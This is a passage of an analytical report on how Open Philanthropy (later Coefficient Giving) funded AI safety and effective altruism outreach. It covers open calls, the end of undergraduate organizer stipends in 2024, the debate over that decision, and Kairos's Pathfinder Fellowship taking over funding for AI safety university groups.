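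The earlier call for longtermist outreach had included AI risk as one topic. AI risk now had its own call, and a second call covered effective altruism and all other topics. Neither used the word "longtermism". The second call invited programs for people at any career stage, rather than for people aged 15 to 25 as the earlier call had.

Media projects about effective altruism fitted neither call but were still eligible for funding, and Rose and Bergal told applicants whose projects fell outside the calls to use the team's general form. Rose also told a forum user that the team was happy to receive proposals for media about the movement's ideas and practices, and offered a quick opinion on early ones. Neither call came with a budget, so they are evidence of what the team wanted to receive but not of how it divided its money.

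### AI Safety Camp

Rose rarely discusses rejected applications in public, but he did in a 2025 comment on AI Safety Camp. Rose, who had evaluated the camp himself, denied that its leaders' part in protests had counted against it. He noted that the post a forum writer had linked to as evidence came out after the team made its decision.

He added that for AI safety talent programs generally, involvement in protests was "quite unlikely" to be a significant factor on its own. This leaves open whether it might count alongside other concerns, or for other kinds of grantee. Rose didn't say why the team had turned the camp down.

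### Money and projects in 2026

Both 2024 calls were still open in 2026. Rose and Bergal had expected to make most decisions within eight weeks. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* and *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* now allow three months. The longer wait is consistent with the funder's shortage of grantmakers.

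Much more money may become available. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers giving to all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Some funders of AI safety already expect to give far more. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated table, shows Longview Philanthropy's funding rising from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that all philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 totaled less than $5 billion, and cites a forecast under which the field could receive that much every year.

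Rose's statement that money wasn't the limit therefore seems even more accurate than it did in 2022, but a call for proposals is no longer the obvious remedy. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how one group of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving closed an open call after many critical gaps had attracted no good applications, so that its staff could work out what was missing and find people to do it. This approach takes much more staff time per dollar. A commenter on Bergal's 2026 post responded differently to the same prospect of new money, arguing that if good projects and people are about to become the limiting factor, funders should pay for capacity building now, because programs take time to set up and produce results.

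Bergal's own list of projects is more specific about whom to reach. She wants:

- writing and videos about AI risk for new audiences;
- retreats where university students meet professionals;
- events that bring together thoughtful people who disagree about AI;
- introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics;
- large conferences on AI risk for newcomers;
- programs for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area.

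The list still includes students, but it no longer centers on them as it did in 2021. The change makes sense if useful work has to happen soon, because a policymaker or experienced engineer already has the position or skills that a 15-year-old would need years to acquire.

Bergal also thinks some kinds of project are more likely to succeed than others. A few books and blogs have been enormously influential, but most people who produce content should expect a small audience. Programs and events can achieve a good deal without being exceptionally well made, so she considers them a better choice for more people. She encourages part-time efforts too, and notes that full-time Stanford students started MATS. The team had moved away from part-time work in translation, where each small grant took up staff time, but a part-time project that grows into something like MATS is worth far more than the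 staff time it takes.

Recruiting experienced people has its own drawbacks. One commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should switch. Another replied that AI safety needs managers, recruiters and communicators as well as researchers, and mentioned two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that such a move can succeed, but the reply leaves out what their old field lost. In the multiplier argument, a recruit's previous work is worth nothing, which is a much safer assumption for an undergraduate than for a doctor.

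## Funding university groups and ending undergraduate stipends

Another of the team's programs, the University Group Organizer Fellowship, mainly served undergraduates. From 2022 it paid people to run student groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects, and covered the groups' expenses. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, the fellowship was meant to replace two CEA programs for campus organizers and, unlike CEA's work with selected "focus" universities, was open to groups anywhere.

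### What the fellowship paid for

Bergal and Zabel introduced the program in a 2022 forum post. Zabel hoped it would lead to more groups on AI safety and other specific risks, because plenty of people would want to prevent a catastrophe without accepting effective altruism's philosophy. Bergal looked for organizers who were open-minded, understood their subject, cared about the group and wouldn't put people off. She worried more about ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the ideas than about unambitious ones, because the ambitious organizers could misrepresent those ideas to more people. By the time of the post, the team had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated.

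That August the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller funder of the movement's projects, stopped taking applications from most university groups. It put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68 percent and its own at just under 85 percent, and thought a stricter standard was probably right. It was short of staff and believed Open Philanthropy could give the groups more thought. It also acknowledged that one funder's mistakes would now affect more groups.

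Open Philanthropy initially advertised full-time rates of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for American undergraduates, or about $22 to $38 an hour for a 40-hour week, prorated for part-time work. By late 2024, it was offering undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour and other part-time organizers $25 to $32. The top of the undergraduate range had fallen by about 30 percent. Most of the grants to individuals were for 15 hours a week or less. Groups could also get money for food, books, retreats and other expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

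The annual figures drew attention outside the movement. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article, reported that student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year plus expenses. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that this was possible only for a student who took a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants to organizers were much smaller. The employee cited one American group's $7,500 budget as typical: $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat.

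By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million to fellows at more than 100 universities and other places, including some in Kenya, Vietnam and Chile. This was a small part of the team's giving but involved a great many small grants.

### The December 2024 changes

In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) announced on December 10 that the team would stop funding effective altruism groups and stop paying undergraduates to organize groups of any kind. Both changes applied to new applications after the end of the year.

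| Cost | Main funder in late 2024 | Main funder from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses of EA groups | Open Philanthropy and CEA | CEA |
| Expenses of AI safety groups | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| Undergraduate organizers' time | Open Philanthropy | None |
| Graduate students' time, EA groups | Open Philanthropy | None |
| Graduate students' time, other groups | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |

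The last row reflects a correction Rose made on January 21, 2025. His original post ended stipends for all student organizers, but he edited it to say that the team would keep paying graduate students who ran groups outside effective altruism. He called the failure to distinguish them from undergraduates "an oversight". He explained that paying graduate students for their time is less unusual and that they generally give up more valuable work to organize a group.

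Rose moved the effective altruism groups to CEA mainly because small grants to students take a lot of attention to do well. CEA already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew much more about how their groups were doing. He thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but wasn't set up to be an excellent one. He also said that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. He described the connection between this and the move as indirect and said Good Ventures was not withdrawing from university groups.

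Two years earlier, the EA Infrastructure Fund had given up university groups partly because it expected Rose's team to have more time for them. Zabel was less sure, and warned in 2022 that the team had set aside less staff time for this work than CEA had, and that groups might suffer from slow decisions and too little support. Rose's explanation suggests that Zabel was right to worry.

The move also changed the funding available to effective altruism groups. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024), Open Philanthropy had let them spend expense money flexibly, whereas CEA set amounts for particular expenses. CEA had taken over funding for the two full-time organizers of such groups that summer, but it had no system for paying part-time organizers and said it would study whether to create one. It had already suspended guaranteed stipends in its own support program in late 2023.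 In May 2025, CEA's *Important announcement for groups* announced a temporary halt to payouts while Effective Ventures closed down its grantmaking systems.

### What the stipends achieved

Rose described ending undergraduate stipends as a "tough and non-obvious call". The team had surveyed organizers it funded and found that, on average, stipends increased their motivation, the hours they worked and how effective they thought they were. He called the effect substantive but "not enormous". Some organizers would not have run a group without the money.

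The same surveys found that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that organizers avoided mentioning the money for fear of that reaction. Rose added that student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates for part-time organizing.

He published no figures, so it is hard to say how large either effect was. The reported benefits are somewhat doubtful because people who receive money have a reason to say that it helps. Their reports of disapproval are more credible because they gave the funder a reason to stop paying. But those reports are still secondhand, and an organizer who is embarrassed about being paid may overestimate how much other students care.

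The surveys also couldn't show whether good pay had attracted better organizers, which was central to Zabel's 2022 case for higher pay. She was confident that raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For one organizer working 10 hours a week over a 30-week academic year, the raise would cost $4,500, or $90,000 for each additional very strong group. To find out whether higher pay has this effect, the team would have had to compare applicants at different pay rates rather than ask current organizers how hard they work.

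### Weirdness points

Rose explained his decision with the idea of "spending weirdness points wisely". Most people will put up with only so much strangeness from someone trying to persuade them, so advocates should save it for what matters most. An organizer who already has to explain why AI might cause a catastrophe would be better off not having to defend a stipend as well. Rose cited *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022), in which Rosenfeld, who later became his colleague, worried that outsiders saw the movement's spending as wasteful and self-serving. Rose acknowledged that the movement spent far less freely by 2024, but thought some of the problem remained.

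Rose kept paying for food and retreats because he thought they offered more benefit for the cost than stipends did, even though such generous funding is unusual at some universities.

The decision on stipends could be close, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unpaid organizer does 100 units of outreach, and a stipend raises that to 120. If students are 15 percent less receptive to a paid organizer, the effective outreach is 120 × 0.85 = 102 units, a gain of only 2 percent. If receptiveness falls by more than about 17 percent, the stipend does more harm than good, even before counting its cost.

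At $24 an hour, the organizer in the earlier example would receive a stipend of $7,200 a year. A 2 percent gain would justify that cost only if the funder valued the group's unpaid work at $360,000 a year or more. If other students didn't mind the stipend at all, the gain would be 20 percent, and the work would need to be worth only $36,000 a year. The decision therefore depends heavily on how other students react, which the team's surveys measured least directly.

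### The argument over appearances

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, objected in the comments on Rose's post. He argued that a funder that makes less cost-effective grants to look frugal is wasting money. He also thought organizers would have more to explain, because a group that teaches students to judge spending by its results would have to admit that paying its organizers made sense by that standard, but that the funder had stopped because people found it odd. He expected ending the stipends to lose more respect in the long run than paying them had.

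Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. If Open Philanthropy believed that the stipends did less good once it counted students' reactions, ending them was the cost-effective choice and compromised no principle. Habryka answered that such reasoning could justify misrepresenting almost any principle if the misrepresentation had good effects. He said the funder was relying in this case on the ignorance of the students the groups hoped to teach.

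Stein-Perlman was right to count even unreasonable reactions, because a student who leaves over the organizer's pay is still lost to the group. Habryka's worry about deception is serious in general, but it fits this case poorly because Rose explained his reasons in public.

Habryka made a better point about value when he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that university groups outperformed most of their other grants by a substantial margin. If so, even a small improvement in a group could be worth several thousand dollars. Another commenter, David T, doubted that this applied to the stipends. Paid organizers may do more work than volunteers without doing more per dollar, and Rose hadn't claimed that they did more per dollar. David T added that paying organizers could weaken a group's appeal to altruism, and that almost every other student society relies on volunteers for the same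 tasks. University groups could have a high return overall even if the stipends had a low one.

Another commenter, who knew none of the people involved, advised reading Habryka's criticism in light of a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, which had apparently stopped funding Lightcone. The conflict may explain Habryka's tone, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

Rose's decision was a change from 2022, when Zabel considered that stipends might look frivolous but said the team preferred to explain unusual choices rather than avoid ones that "otherwise seem good out of fear of social censure". She also called higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years, which left room for a later change of mind.

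Zabel also thought AI safety groups could pay organizers well without seeming strange, because people associate the subject with the highly paid technology industry and because such groups don't claim to be the best use of money. If she was right, the case for ending stipends was weaker for AI safety groups than for effective altruism groups. Rose ended stipends for both, and his post didn't discuss the difference.

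### Students who need the money

A commenter named Jason suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need and capping them at ordinary campus wages. Running a group can help someone get a job in the field, so he worried that unpaid organizing would favor students whose families could support them.

One organizer commented on CEA's announcement that she had expected to need a job to cover her living costs and didn't think she could combine it with her studies and running a group. She was her group's only organizer and called her Open Philanthropy grant "a game changer". Another commenter guessed that few applicants were in her position. A third pointed out that paid work is normal for students, citing a survey in which 56 percent of full-time British undergraduates had jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. CEA's Joris Pijpers agreed that stipends were probably decisive for some organizers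 and said the important question was how many.

It matters because the same average can describe very different situations. Suppose stipends increase the total work of ten organizers by 25 percent. All ten might be doing a quarter more, or eight might be doing what they would have done for free while the other two would have quit without the stipend. In the second case, a need-based program could keep all the benefit for a fifth of the money, and far fewer organizers would have to defend taking a stipend. But those two would be hard to identify, and one commenter noted that applicants often have reasons not to mention money problems.

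### Kairos takes over AI safety groups

Open Philanthropy kept funding the AI safety groups for only about seven more months. On July 22, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups and runs a research mentorship program, would fund them from then on. In a notice on behalf of Rose's team, Open Philanthropy said it was closing its university program. It had previously seen no clear candidate to take over these groups, but now considered Kairos a strong organization that could give students more active support. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended a grant of $886,285 to Kairos for advising, workshops and mentorship.

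Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship gave groups both money and regular calls with an experienced organizer. Each group received an initial $500, then drew up a budget with its mentor's help. Covarrubias and Topaz expected the standard for acceptance and the level of funding to stay about the same. Organizers of groups without a legal entity would get a payment card with a spending limit instead of a transfer to their own bank accounts, an arrangement that would simplify their taxes. Experienced organizers who didn't want mentoring could apply for money alone at any time of year.

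Pathfinder was only for groups working on AI safety or policy. Open Philanthropy's program had also been open to biosecurity and forecasting groups, according to its 2025 application page, and Pathfinder didn't replace that funding.

Kairos kept Rose's distinction between undergraduates and graduate students. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) describes a round with a July 2026 deadline. Groups could request money for expenses ranging from computing power to speakers and pizza. Graduate students could apply for a stipend, but the listing includes none for undergraduates.

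Rose wrote in 2024 that neither of his changes reflected a lower opinion of student groups, and the team repeated this when it handed over the AI safety groups. In 2026, Bergal wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that university groups were "(still) extremely neglected" relative to what they had achieved. She was encouraging people to apply for jobs at Kairos at the time, but the funder's later spending suggests she meant it. Kairos (2026) reported receiving $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The grant covers all of Kairos's programs, so it can't be compared directly with the $5.9 million that went to organizers under the old fellowship.

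Kairos says Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos has also identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after joining one of its programs, though it doesn't say how many came through university groups. It estimates that its most promising participants now begin useful work within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. For Pathfinder, "most promising" means roughly the top 30 percent, so the typical member of a student group may take much longer.

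Kairos has grown from three employees in January 2026 to 12. With the new money, it plans to start groups at more top universities and to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups. Professional organizers may therefore do some of the work that undergraduates once received stipends to do.
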